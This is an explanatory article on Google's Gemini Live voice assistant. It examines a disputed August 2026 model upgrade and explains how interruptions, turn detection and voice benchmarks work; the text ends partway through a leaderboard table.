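# Gemini Live's reported August 2026 upgrade for interruptions, visuals and multiple languages

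## What was Gemini Live before August 2026, and how does a live voice model work?

Gemini Live is the spoken conversation mode of Gemini, Google's AI assistant app. The user can interrupt an answer, show the assistant something through the phone's camera, or ask it to add an event to a calendar. The product runs on a live dialogue model, which takes in a continuous stream of speech, and often video, and answers in speech. Google has changed that model more than once since it launched Gemini Live in August 2024.

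On 26 August 2026 the technology site TechRadar reported another such change, saying that a new model, Gemini 3.5 Live, had made Gemini Live better at handling interruptions, live visuals, mixed languages and background tools. Other records of that day suggest that the model did not ship, and that the promised abilities came on 15 September with Gemini 3.8 Live. Assessing the report therefore requires knowing what Gemini Live could already do that summer.

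Users start Gemini Live on an Android phone or tablet by tapping a Live button or saying "Hey Google, let's talk Live", according to the October 2026 version of Google's help page *Talk naturally with Gemini Live*. The conversation can continue while they use other apps or lock the phone, but it cannot start on a locked screen. A mute button turns off the microphone and lets the assistant keep talking. When the conversation ends, the app shows a transcript, and the user can continue the chat by typing. Gemini Live also runs on iPhones and, according to Google's *Use Gemini Live on Android XR*, on devices with Android XR, the company's system for headsets and glasses.

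### From the 2024 launch to the 2026 redesign

Google launched Gemini Live on 13 August 2024, in English and only for paying subscribers with Android phones. In *Gemini makes your mobile device a powerful AI assistant*, Hsiao (2024), the Google vice president responsible for the app, compared hands-free use to a regular phone call and said users could choose from ten voices. Hsiao wrote that large language models, the systems that generate Gemini's answers, handle complicated requests better than older assistants did, but acknowledged that they often take a moment longer over simple ones.

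Access widened over the following months. Google opened the mode to Android users without a subscription, though it initially couldn't connect to apps such as Gmail, according to PhoneArena's *Google’s Gemini Live is now available to all free users*. iPhone owners got it on 14 November 2024 with a dedicated Gemini app, according to Google's *Release Notes* (2026). Customers of Google Workspace, the company's office software for businesses and schools, got access on 9 May 2025, the day Google published *Conduct in-depth two-way conversations with Gemini Live* (2025).

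Interruption, or barge-in, means that the user starts speaking while the assistant is still speaking. It is the oldest of the abilities in the August 2026 report. Hsiao told users on the first day that they could "interrupt mid-response" to go deeper into a point. The feature evidently needed more work. Around December 2025, Google released two updates to Gemini Live and promised "less talking over each other", according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app and AI Mode adding product checkout*. Users can also turn off spoken interruption and still stop an answer by tapping the screen.

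Gemini Live gained support for several languages in steps. Walter (2024), in *New in Gemini*, announced on 3 October 2024 that Gemini Live would support more than 40 languages on Android, with a limit of two per device, which the user had to choose in the settings. Early in 2025 Android Authority reported that people could use several languages in one conversation without changing those settings. By the end of that year Google's *Gemini Drops*, a digest of new features, listed switching between languages as something to try in Gemini Live. In mid-2025 Google's *Advanced audio dialog and generation with Gemini 2.5* advertised to developers a model that let people "mix languages within the same phrase", and the July 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Live API overview* still listed "seamless multilingual switching" as a feature of a model of that generation.

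In March 2025, Google began letting Gemini Live users share their camera or phone screen during a conversation. On 7 April it extended this to everyone with a Pixel 9 or Samsung Galaxy S25 (Sheth, *5 ways to use Gemini Live with camera and screen sharing*, 2025). Nine days later Google promised it free to all Android users (Engadget, *Gemini live video and screen sharing is now free for Android users*, 2025), and in May iPhone users got it free too (Google, *Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful*). That August Google added visual guidance, which let the app highlight an object in the camera picture, such as the right tool in a toolbox. The feature was due on Pixel 10 phones first, on 28 August 2025, and was to start reaching other Android phones the same week (Google, *Gemini Live*).

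In the same post, Google announced that Gemini Live would connect to Google Calendar, Keep (notes) and Tasks, so users could ask aloud for a reminder or a shopping list. By October 2026 the help page listed more than 25 connected apps and services, including Spotify, YouTube and Google Home, but people signed in with a work or school account could use only Calendar, Keep and Tasks.

The last large change before August 2026 was a redesign of the whole Gemini app on 19 May. Google built Gemini Live, previously a separate mode, into the main chat so that users could switch between typing and talking in one thread. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) also describes a reworked microphone button, meant to let people think aloud "without getting cut off mid-thought". The app could now show maps and weather cards during a conversation. Google counted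 more than 900 million monthly users at the time for the Gemini app as a whole, not for its voice mode alone.

According to Google's announcements, all three abilities existed well before the reported upgrade, so an August model could have improved them but not introduced them.

### How a chain of programs answers a spoken question

Suppose a traveller asks in a worried voice, "Is the last train still running?" For years, developers built voice assistants by joining three programs, according to Saboo and Akil's *A developer's guide to Gemini Live API in Vertex AI* (2025). Speech-to-text turns the traveller's question into written words, a large language model writes a reply, and text-to-speech turns the reply into sound.

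The phone first records the question as a series of numbers. At the rate that Google's live models use, 16,000 samples a second with 16 bits each, three seconds of speech come to 48,000 samples, or 96,000 bytes. Voice activity detection, the component that decides from the sound whether someone is speaking, then has to find the end of the traveller's turn. (A turn is one uninterrupted stretch of speech by the user or the assistant.) People pause in the middle of sentences, so a short silence proves little, and the system lets some time go by before it treats the question as finished. In the plainest version of the chain the three programs now run one after another, and their delays add up:

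time to first audio = silence wait + transcription + writing the reply + producing the first sound

Time to first audio is the delay the traveller notices between the end of the question and the first sound of the answer. Engineers can shorten it by overlapping the steps, such as by transcribing while the user is still talking or voicing the first sentence of a reply before the rest has been generated. Saboo and Akil nonetheless blame the chain for the awkward pauses of older assistants. Both work for Google and were promoting the chain's replacement, and they did not say how much time it saves.

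The first step, transcription, loses the worry in the traveller's voice. The transcript holds the same six words and question mark as it would if someone had asked out of idle curiosity, and the later programs receive only that text. Transcription errors also carry through, so if "train" is transcribed as "tram", the language model will answer a question about trams.

### What native audio changes

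Native audio is a design in which one model takes in and produces sound directly, without separate speech-to-text and text-to-speech steps. The traveller's question now enters the model as sound, with its pitch and pace intact. Saboo and Akil argue that this lets a model pick up tone and emotion as well as words, and answer an upset caller in a suitable manner. The model also generates the voice of the reply, so it can in principle speak more slowly or more gently. Its answer leaves Google's servers in small chunks, and the phone can play the first of them while the others are still on their way. The sum becomes shorter:

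time to first audio = silence wait + producing the first sound

The system still waits for silence before the model answers. The default wait is about 800 milliseconds, according to the October 2026 version of Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, and Google recommends 500 to 800. With a wait of only 100 or 200 milliseconds, the system mistakes natural pauses for the end of the turn and splits one sentence into fragments, which the model receives one by one, without the context that joined them. With two seconds or more, every answer feels late. Even a very fast native audio model can therefore leave the traveller in silence for most of a second, and some of what users experience as a slow or impatient assistant comes from this setting rather than the model.

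### Sessions, tokens and the context window

Outside developers reach Google's live models through the Live API. It keeps one connection open in both directions, while most online services handle each request and reply separately. The app streams microphone audio to the model continuously and can also send text and, if the user shares a camera, video as still images at up to one per second. The model's spoken answers return over the same connection, which Google calls a session in its specifications for app developers.

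The model processes text, sound and images as tokens, which are small units such as a word or part of a word, a brief slice of sound, or a piece of a picture. Sound uses tokens at a fixed rate per second, however much is said. The context window is the amount of audio, video and text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. For a Live API session it is about 128,000 tokens, which Google says is enough for roughly 15 minutes of conversation with sound alone, or 2 minutes with sound and video.

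Developers can extend sessions beyond these limits. The server can compress the earlier part of a session so that the session still fits, presumably by condensing or dropping the oldest material, and an app can resume a session after the connection closes, which happens after about ten minutes. The limits apply to products that developers build on the Live API. Gemini Live may manage its conversations differently, but it has the same underlying constraint. If an assistant loses track of what the user said fifteen minutes ago, the conversation may have become too long for the model to hold.

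### Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the model before the reported upgrade

In December 2025, Google began adding an updated native audio model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, to Gemini Live (Xu and Sainath, *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions*). Xu and Sainath wrote that the model brought native audio to Search Live, the spoken version of Google Search, for the first time. They did not say this about Gemini Live, so it may already have had an earlier native audio model.

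Three months later, on 26 March 2026, Wu and Ding (2026) introduced its successor in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*. Gemini Live was using this model when the August reports appeared. Wu and Ding promised faster responses and said the assistant could follow the thread of a conversation "for twice as long". Google later put the speed gain at 20%. At that rate, an answer that used to begin after one second would begin after about 0.8 seconds, which a user might just notice. But Google published neither the earlier response time in milliseconds nor the length of the old memory in minutes or tokens, so outsiders can't check either claim from the announcements.

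Fortin and Schaeff (2026) told developers in *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* that the model supported more than 90 languages and was better at separating speech from background noise such as traffic or a television. But Google's specifications for app developers still listed only 24 languages in August 2026. Google also released the model's benchmark scores on tool use and on speech with interruptions and hesitations.

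In their launch post, Wu and Ding described the model as better at adjusting its answers to a frustrated or confused speaker. But the June 2026 version of Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview* listed "affective dialogue", the setting that adapts the style of an answer to the user's tone, as not yet supported. Both statements can be true, because a model may react to tone without offering developers a switch for it, but the launch post alone suggests a more complete feature than developers received. By default, the model also spent as little time as possible on reasoning, to answer quickly.

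The clearest gap was that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live could not talk while it waited for a tool. When it made a function call, which is a structured request for another program or model to do something such as search for a flight, it did not start its answer until the result came back. If Gemini Live worked the same way as the developer version, a user who asked for a slow search had to wait for it. Talking while a tool works in the background would therefore have been the only new kind of capability in the August report.

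Google did not record this model's arrival in the app's release notes. The 26 March 2026 entry covers importing chats from other assistants but not the new voice model, and the December 2025 entries omit its predecessor too. After the May redesign, the notes contain nothing more about Gemini Live up to 29 July. Because Google has left new voice models out of the notes before, a missing entry is weak evidence that it did not change the voice model.

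## What did Google release on 26 August 2026?

On 26 August 2026 Google released a speech-to-text model, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, and added four features to Gemini Live. Google's developer records for that day list no new live dialogue model, but TechRadar reported one, probably because Google had planned to announce it and then held it back.

### TechRadar's report

Graham Barlow wrote in TechRadar's *Google just fixed one of the most annoying things* that Google had upgraded Gemini Live with a new model, Gemini 3.5 Live. He claimed that it was better than the old model at handling mid-sentence interruptions, live visuals, mixed languages and background tools. Barlow called the old model "Gemini 3.1 Live", evidently meaning Gemini 3.1 Flash Live.

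Barlow wrote that Google considered the model a major improvement. The article is inconsistent about timing, since it says that Google "has upgraded" Gemini Live but that the new model "will be better". Barlow also wrote that Gemini Live could not yet use other tools, although Google had announced connections to Calendar, Keep and Tasks a year earlier. The article is therefore weak evidence of what Gemini Live could do before that day, though its claims about the new model may still be correct.

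*Google Gemini Live 大幅升級* (何, 2026), published in Taiwan on the morning of 27 August, summarised TechRadar's article and said that Google had released two models for developers at the same time, Gemini 3.5 Live Experimental and Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. Both were reportedly available through Google AI Studio, a website for trying out and building with the company's models, and the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, a service for businesses. 何 credited TechRadar for the account of the upgrade, so the two articles do not independently confirm each other.

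The Taiwanese article also appears to mix up two models. To illustrate how Gemini 3.5 Live understood images, 何 described the Gemini app on Mac, where users can ask aloud for a summary of a local file or for a picture at the cursor. Google credited the same abilities to Gemini 3.5 Transcribe in that model's launch post, *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*.

### What Google recorded

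Google publishes separate release notes for the Gemini app and the Gemini API, its interface for developers. The API notes (Google, 2026) list the updated native audio model under 12 December 2025, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live under 26 March 2026 and Gemini 3.8 Live under 15 September. The entry for 26 August covers only Gemini 3.5 Transcribe and its streaming version, Transcribe Live. Neither Gemini 3.5 Live nor Gemini 3.5 Live Experimental appears in any entry up to 13 October.

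A missing entry in these notes is stronger evidence than one in the app's notes, because Google had left new voice models out of the app's notes before. Developers have to put a model's exact name in their programs to use it, so Google can hardly offer them a model without publishing its name somewhere.

Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026) tracks changes to Google's developer documentation, which is useful because Google can edit its release notes afterwards. At 18:03 UTC on 26 August, the log recorded new transcription guides, a page for Gemini 3.5 Transcribe and the model's prices, but no new live dialogue model. About two hours earlier, Android Authority had published its report on the day's announcement.

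On the same day Google's AI laboratory published a model card, a document that describes a model's design, limitations and safety tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) covers the three models in its title and no Gemini 3.5 Live. None of the three fits Barlow's description:

- Gemini 3.5 Live Translate answers in speech, but only to translate what someone has said. According to Google's *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, the model does not support function calls, and its latest update dates from June 2026.
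- The two Transcribe models take in sound and text but no video, and return only text. They cannot hold a spoken conversation, so there is no spoken answer for a user to interrupt.

Google's later descriptions of its models also omit Gemini 3.5 Live. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* page presents Gemini 3.8 Live as a major advance over "our predecessor, Gemini 3.1", and its table of current models does not include Gemini 3.5 Live. *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep* (Li, 2026), published when the 3.8 models appeared, likewise describes them as following the March release of 3.1 Flash Live. Together with the API notes, these descriptions make a public release in August very unlikely, although a company may prefer to compare a new model with an older and weaker one, and might leave out a model it had released only as an experiment.

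In other coverage of the day's audio news, Engadget's *Google says its latest Gemini transcription model can turn your ramblings into* and 9to5Google's *Google launches Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* led with transcription and presented Transcribe as the new model. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026), a recap published on 1 September, again featured Transcribe and the new Gemini Live functions.

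### Did Google hold a model back?

The best clue is a correction to Android Authority's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.5 Transcribe to improve real-time dialogue* (2026). The site published the article at noon New York time on 26 August and changed it shortly before eight that evening. According to a note at the end, the editors removed a reference to "future Gemini models not yet launching". Android Authority had therefore included at least one unreleased model in its account of the day's news, though no models are named in the note.

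Parts of the earlier version seem to have survived. The article still opens with new "models" for dialogue and speech recognition, although Transcribe handles only recognition. It also lists Search Live, Gemini Live, Docs, Keep and Gmail as products where Transcribe is rolling out to everyone. For general users, Google listed only the Mac app, voice typing on Android and, at a later date, Chrome. Most of the additional products on Android Authority's list already had, or were about to get, a mode for spoken conversation. Three weeks later, Li's headline put Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking in three of them: Gemini Live, Gmail and Keep. The longer list may therefore have belonged to a live dialogue model whose name the editors had deleted.

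Companies often give journalists an announcement early, on condition that they publish nothing before an agreed time. If Google did this and then dropped one of the models, a reporter who missed the change could have published an article like Barlow's. This would explain why two outlets wrote about an unreleased model on the same day, and why one of them corrected itself within hours.

Barlow could instead have misunderstood the news about Transcribe. The names are easy to confuse, especially as TuttoAndroid's *Google ha annunciato il modello Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* (2026) also calls the model "Gemini 3.5 Live Transcribe". Transcribe can follow a speaker who switches languages, and in the Mac app it works with what is on the screen and calls on other Gemini models in the background. These abilities roughly match three of Barlow's four claims, but not the headline claim of better handling of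 interruptions. A mix-up also doesn't explain the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Live, since Google compared Transcribe with Chirp 3, its previous transcription model. Android Authority's deleted reference would need a separate explanation.

Google might also have switched some Gemini Live users to a new model without offering it to developers, and the API notes would not show such a trial. But a separate Google announcement that day, *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live* (Joshi, 2026), described four new features and no new voice model. Joshi, the director of product management for Gemini Live, would have had an obvious reason to advertise a new voice there.

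Developers almost certainly did not get Gemini 3.5 Live on 26 August, and Gemini Live users very likely did not get it either. Google had probably prepared the model and then withdrew it, but the evidence for this is one news report and a correction that gives no names. Google's release notes and model card give no reason for a withdrawal. The reason could have been anything from a technical fault to a change of schedule.

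It is less clear whether the withdrawn model later became Gemini 3.8 Live. In *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe*, on 15 September, Fortin and Schaeff (2026) presented a live dialogue model and Transcribe together to developers, much as 何 had described in August. Google DeepMind advertises the new generation as able to work on background tasks while speaking, understand visual input and judge when to talk or stay silent. These abilities resemble three of Barlow's claims, but they do not include handling mixed languages. Google may have renamed the August model, particularly since the number 3.5 looked old after the release of Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 models. It may equally have replaced the model with a different one.

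### What reached users and developers

Gemini 3.5 Transcribe turns speech into text in more than 85 languages. One version transcribes recordings, and the other transcribes live speech. The model can remove filler words and follow a speaker's self-corrections, so that "Tuesday, no, Wednesday" becomes "Wednesday". Developers can supply up to 1,000 special terms, such as product names, for it to recognise.

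The main change on 26 August was that outside developers could now build on the model. Little of the release was new to the public. Google said in its launch post that people were already using the model in the Gemini app on Macs and in Rambler, a voice typing feature of its Android keyboard Gboard. The Mac version worked in English, and Rambler was available only in selected countries and languages.

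Google gave conflicting accounts of whether the model was still in preview. The launch post said it was in "public preview" for developers and businesses, while the API release notes of the same day listed it as generally available. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* page for business customers is labelled "Preview". Developers could use the model either way, but companies often consider previews unsuitable for products that customers depend on.

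Even if Android Authority was right that Transcribe was coming to Gemini Live, this would not be the upgrade TechRadar described. A native audio model works without a transcript, so better transcription would probably have improved the written record of a conversation without changing the assistant's spoken behaviour.

The new Gemini Live features let users sort their Gmail inbox by voice. One feature, Personal Intelligence, let the assistant draw on past chats and connected Google apps, and another, Daily Brief, gave a spoken summary of the day's messages and appointments. Gemini Live could also pass longer jobs to Spark, Google's agent for tasks with several steps.

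Joshi gave the subscription limits for these features, and Android Authority's *Gemini Live is learning to walk the walk after talking the talk* (2026) repeated them. The technology site Thurrott reported the regional limits.

| Feature in Gemini Live | Subscription | Region |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail inbox by voice | None | Worldwide |
| Personal Intelligence | None | Worldwide |
| Daily Brief | Google AI Plus or higher | United States |
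| Spark | Google AI Pro or higher | United States |

Readers outside the United States could easily miss the regional limits. Joshi's footnotes listed only the subscription requirements, and 石井 (2026), in *新機能4つ！「Gemini Live」Gemini Spark統合など展開*, repeated them for readers in Japan without mentioning a regional restriction. Spark was already available more widely. According to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026), the company began rolling it out on 14 July to Google AI Ultra subscribers in most countries where the Gemini app operates, but not in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland or Nigeria. Pro subscribers in the United States followed two days later. An Ultra subscriber outside the United States could therefore have Spark in the Gemini app but be unable to use it through Gemini Live.

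The Next Web's *Gemini Live gains agentic tasks, voice inbox control and personal intelligence* (2026) also lists four additions to Gemini Live. They differ from Barlow's four, but both lists include some form of background help. Spark works in the background, so American Pro subscribers did gain some of that help in Gemini Live that day. Google did this by connecting Gemini Live to an agent it already had, which it could do without changing the voice model.

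### The releases that followed

In the first days of September, Google made Gmail Live, Docs Live and Keep Live generally available, according to 9to5Google's *Google rolling out Gmail Live, Docs Live, and Keep Live* (2026). These are voice modes inside the individual apps, not parts of Gemini Live. The names are confusing because Gemini Live had gained its own Gmail feature only about a week earlier, so people could now use the same inbox by voice from either app.

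Google released its two new live dialogue models on 15 September, twenty days after TechRadar's report, and made both generally available to developers the same day. In *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*, Ouyang and Jaganathan (2026) called them Google's most advanced live dialogue models. In the API release notes, Google recommended Gemini 3.8 Live for most conversations that need quick answers, and Extended Thinking for those that need more reasoning in the background. According to Li's headline, Gemini Live uses Extended Thinking.

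Gemini 4 Live replaced that generation on 2 December, after eleven weeks. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live* (McNeal, 2026) describes speed as the main change. Google put the time to first audio at 0.39 seconds, less than a third of the figure for Gemini 3.8 Live. The release also included a new translation model.

| Date in 2026 | Release | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August | Gemini 3.5 Transcribe and Transcribe Live | Gemini API and Google's platform for businesses; also in the Gemini app on Macs and in Rambler on Android |
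| 26 August | Four features in Gemini Live | Two worldwide, two for paying subscribers in the United States |
| About 1 September | Live translation option in Gemini Live | Exact date and countries uncertain |
| Week of 3 September | Gmail Live, Docs Live and Keep Live | General availability in the respective apps |
| 15 September | Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | Gemini API; Extended Thinking also in Gemini Live, Gmail and Keep |
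| 2 December | Gemini 4 Live | Gemini app, Search Live, Samsung's smart glasses, Gemini API, AI Studio and the programming tool Antigravity |
| 2 December | Gemini 4 Live Translate | Google Translate on Android and iPhones, smart glasses, Gemini API and AI Studio; Google Meet for Google AI subscribers |

Reviewers who tested Gemini Live in late August or early September 2026 almost certainly used Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, even if they believed the upgrade had arrived. Those who tested it between mid-September and the end of November mostly used the 3.8 generation. Because Google introduces new models gradually, the date alone does not show which model a reviewer used in the first days after 15 September or 2 December.

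## What happens when a user interrupts the assistant?

The headline claim in Barlow's TechRadar article was that Gemini Live handled interruptions better. Users had been able to interrupt it since 2024, so the claim was about how well this worked. A new model can improve only part of that, because handling interruptions also depends on the phone, a detector on Google's servers and the app's record of the conversation.

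### From the first word to silence

The traveller from the earlier example might interrupt the assistant's answer about the last train to ask, "Wait, is there an earlier one?" The phone's microphone would pick up both the question and the assistant's voice from the loudspeaker. Unless the system corrects for this, the assistant could treat its own speech as an interruption.

Echo cancellation deals with most of this problem. The phone has a copy of the sound it sends to the loudspeaker. A program estimates how that sound will return to the microphone, slightly later and altered by the room, and subtracts the estimate from the recording. Ideally only the traveller's voice remains, but high volume or an echoing room leaves some of the assistant's voice behind. Headphones prevent most of the echo. Google is still working on echo in related products, and McNeal lists automatic echo reduction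 among the improvements in Gemini 4 Live Translate, the translation model of December 2026.

The app then streams the cleaned sound to the server, where voice activity detection keeps running while the assistant talks. When the detector registers speech, the following happens, according to Google's guide to the Live API:

1. The server cancels the answer that the model is generating and discards the unsent part.
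2. It keeps in the session history only what it has already sent to the app.
3. It sends the app a message reporting the interruption.
4. It discards any pending function calls and sends the app their identification numbers.

When the user interrupts, the app also has to stop playback and discard any audio it has received but not yet played. If a developer forgets this step, the assistant keeps talking over the user until that audio runs out, even though the model has already stopped generating. How quickly the assistant goes quiet can therefore differ between apps that use the same model.

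Cancelling a function call doesn't undo what the app has already done. If the traveller had asked for a seat reservation, the app might have sent the request to the railway company before the interruption, and the server's message wouldn't reverse that. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API reference* leaves it to the app to try to undo such effects. Cancelling calls on interruption also makes false alarms more disruptive, because a cough that the detector mistakes for speech can end a search that the user still wanted.

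### A 12-second answer, interrupted after 4 seconds

Suppose the assistant's answer to the traveller lasts 12 seconds and has three parts of about 4 seconds each:

- The last train leaves at 23:40.
- Tonight it goes from platform 7 instead of platform 2.
- It does not stop at the airport.

The traveller starts to speak at 4.0 seconds. If the detector takes 0.2 seconds to register this and the server's message takes another 0.1 seconds to reach the phone, the server cancels the answer at 4.2 seconds and the phone falls silent at 4.3 seconds. By then, the traveller has heard the departure time and perhaps the word "Tonight".

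The session history can contain much more than that. The server generates speech as quickly as possible, not at the speed of playback, according to Google Cloud, and the app can store the surplus until it is time to play it. If generation and playback start together, the amount of speech in the history is:

speech sent = 12 seconds or generation speed × 4.2 seconds, whichever is less

| Generation speed | Speech in the history | Speech the traveller heard | Unheard speech in the history |
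|---|---|---|---|
| Same as playback | 4.2 s | 4.2 s | None |
| Twice playback | 8.4 s | 4.3 s | 4.1 s |
| Three times playback | 12 s | 4.3 s | 7.7 s |

At twice playback speed, the history already includes the change of platform when the traveller asks, "Can I still make the 23:40?" The history shows the change to platform 7 as already announced, so the model may not repeat it, and the traveller could go to platform 2 and miss the train. At three times playback speed, the history contains the whole answer, and the assistant might even refer to the airport warning with "as I mentioned", which would make no sense to someone who never heard it.

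If the history is too short, the assistant only repeats a sentence, which does less harm than a history that includes words the user never heard. Google keeps only what the server has sent, which reduces the more harmful error but does not eliminate it. The server can send words before the user hears them, and faster generation increases the amount sent but not yet heard.

According to Google Cloud's reference, a turn can end after generation does, because the model waits for playback to finish. The server therefore seems to have some estimate of how much the listener has heard. But the documented rule bases the conversation history on what the server has sent, not on that estimate. An app could correct for this by sending the model a short text note about where playback stopped. Gemini Live may do this or something better, since Google builds both the app and the server.

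### Which sounds should stop the assistant?

Voice activity detection detects only whether someone is speaking. To handle an interruption well, the assistant also needs to work out whether that person wants it to stop.

| What happens | What it means | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller says "Wait, is there an earlier one?" | Real interruption | Stop and answer |
| The traveller says "mm-hm" during the answer | Backchannel, a short sound that shows attention and does not ask for the turn | Keep talking |
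| The traveller says "I need to get to, um" and stops | Pause for thought | Keep waiting |
| A friend asks the traveller for some chewing gum | Speech between other people | Keep talking |
| A newsreader speaks on a television in the waiting room | Background noise that contains speech | Keep talking |

A detector that relies on sound alone registers the friend and the newsreader as speech, just as it does the traveller's question. A quiet television might not trigger it, but a friend at the traveller's side probably would. A pause for thought causes the opposite mistake, because the detector correctly registers silence but the system treats that silence as the end of the turn.

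Developers can set the detector's sensitivity separately for the start and the end of speech. Such a detector typically calculates how closely incoming sound resembles speech and reports speech when the result passes a threshold. A more sensitive setting lowers that threshold, so the detector catches more soft-spoken interruptions but also reacts to more coughs, murmurs and distant voices.

Raising the detector's sensitivity can cause more wrong stops than it adds successful interruptions. In an invented example, a long conversation contains 20 real interruptions and 60 other sounds that should not stop the assistant. At low sensitivity, the detector catches 16 of the interruptions and wrongly reacts to 6 of the other sounds. At high sensitivity, it catches 19 interruptions but wrongly reacts to 24 of the other sounds. The user gets three more successful interruptions but also 18 more wrong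 stops. High sensitivity could still be the better choice in a quiet room. At low sensitivity, the detector may miss a soft "yes" or "no".

Two further settings affect how the server detects the start and end of a turn. The first controls how much earlier sound the server adds to the start, because the detector reacts slightly after a word begins. Without this, the model might receive "ait" instead of "wait". The second controls how long the user must be silent before the turn ends. The sample code in Google's guide sets it to 100 milliseconds, far below the range that the same guide recommends. Developers who copy the sample unchanged may well blame the model when this short wait causes it to cut people off.

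Apps can also handle speech detection themselves, for example with a button the user holds down while speaking. This prevents a television from interrupting the assistant, but users can no longer interrupt just by talking. Alternatively, the server can detect when speech starts and the phone can detect when it ends, so the system doesn't have to wait for the server to register a silence.

Better sound detection can't fully solve the problem of the talkative friend, because whether speech is an interruption depends on what the words mean and whom they address. A model can judge both, and the Live API's optional proactive audio setting lets the model leave irrelevant speech unanswered. But going by Google's description, the detector triggers the cancellation, so the setting might prevent an unwanted reply to the friend while the assistant still breaks off its answer. Google DeepMind says its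 3.8 generation can tell direct engagement from background chatter, but the page advertising this ability gives no score for it.

### Turn-based and full-duplex systems

The process described so far is turn-based, even though the connection carries sound in both directions at once. A detector divides the conversation into turns, the model answers after the user's turn, and new speech cancels the answer.

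A full-duplex model listens while it speaks, so it can continue, pause or stop at any point in response to the user's voice. When the traveller says "mm-hm", it can keep talking without stopping first. It can also produce a backchannel of its own while the user tells a long story, which a strictly turn-based system can't do.

OpenAI moved ChatGPT's voice mode to this design on 8 July 2026 with two models, GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini. According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, the voice model handles the conversation and passes harder questions to a separate reasoning model in the background. This helps because a full-duplex speech model that must react to every sound has little time to think.

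Google offers continuous speech in a narrower product, its Gemini 3.5 Live Translate model. *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* contrasts this model, which speaks a few seconds behind the person it is translating, with turn-by-turn systems that wait for the speaker to finish. But an interpreter rarely has to decide whether to give up the turn, so this is not evidence that Google's conversational models can make that decision. For Gemini 3.8 Live, Google's guide still describes the detector and the cancelled answer.

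### What Audio MultiChallenge measures

When Google introduced Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in March 2026, Wu and Ding supported their claims with a score of 36.1% on Audio MultiChallenge, a test by the data company Scale AI. They said it tests instruction following and reasoning "amidst the interruptions and hesitations typical of real-world audio". It does not measure whether the assistant stops when someone interrupts it, though readers could easily take the description that way.

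In *Audio MultiChallenge*, Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025) collected 452 English conversations from 47 speakers, with about 15 hours of user speech. Each person talked to GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro for three to eight turns and tried to provoke a clear mistake. They then listed the conditions a correct final answer would have to meet, about four per conversation.

A model under test receives the conversation so far, with the user's turns as sound and the assistant's as text, and produces only the final answer. A language model then checks the answer against the list, and the answer fails if it misses any condition. In the researchers' comparison, these automatic judgments agreed with human ones 93% of the time.

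Nobody speaks while the tested model is answering, so the test can't show whether a model stops when interrupted, how soon it stops or whether it ignores an "mm-hm". It measures whether a model can make sense of untidy speech. Its largest innovation is a set of conversations in which people correct themselves, for example by ordering four yuccas and then changing the number to six. Other conversations test whether the model remembers earlier details, follows instructions and stays consistent when a user challenges a correct answer. Several of these skills matter after an interruption, once the model has stopped talking.

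The score itself also needs some care. Scale AI's *AudioMultiChallenge*, the public leaderboard, gave these results for models that answer in speech in April 2026:

| Model | Conversations passed | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with thinking | 36.1% | ±4.4 points |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 34.7% | ±4.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live without thinking | 26.8% | ±4.1 points |
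| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio with thinking | 21.5% | ±3.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio without thinking | 13.9% | ±3.2 points |

Wu and Ding wrote that their model led the test, but its lead over OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 was six conversations out of 452, far too few to establish a real difference. The improvement over Google's previous model is much more convincing.

"Thinking" means the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) shows that the 36.1% score required the high thinking setting. The lower Gemini 3.1 result came from the minimal setting, which was the default for developers. Thinking also delays the answer. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, the model took 2.99 seconds to produce its first sound on the high setting and 0.96 seconds on the minimal one. Wu and Ding didn't say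 which setting Gemini Live used, so the 36.1% score may not apply to the assistant people had on their phones.

The highest score in the April standings was 54.7%, from Gemini 3 Pro Preview. That model answered in text and had time to reason before responding, so its score isn't fairly comparable to a live assistant's. The standings also predate Gemini 3.8 Live, so they can't show whether the September release performs better.

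Self-corrections were the hardest category for the leading models that Gosai and colleagues tested, with an average pass rate of 18%. Scale AI reports an average of roughly 13% for conversations with more than eight minutes of user speech, although few conversations were that long. Most models did better with synthetic voices than with real people, which is a reason to be cautious about tests that use artificial speakers.

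### Tests of live turn-taking

Full-Duplex-Bench, which Lin and colleagues published in 2025 and extended the same year, comes closer to the claim in TechRadar's report. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a part of it. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes four measures:

- how often the model stays quiet during a user's natural pause
- how often it takes the turn when the user has finished
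- how often it responds to the question or new topic in an interruption
- how often it continues after a backchannel such as "yeah"

Artificial Analysis combines these into one score for what it calls conversational dynamics. Its leaderboard included the following results in early December 2026. Time to first audio comes from a separate test.

| Model | Turn-taking score | Time to first audio |
|---|---|---|
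| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio (September 2025) | 30.3% | Not listed |
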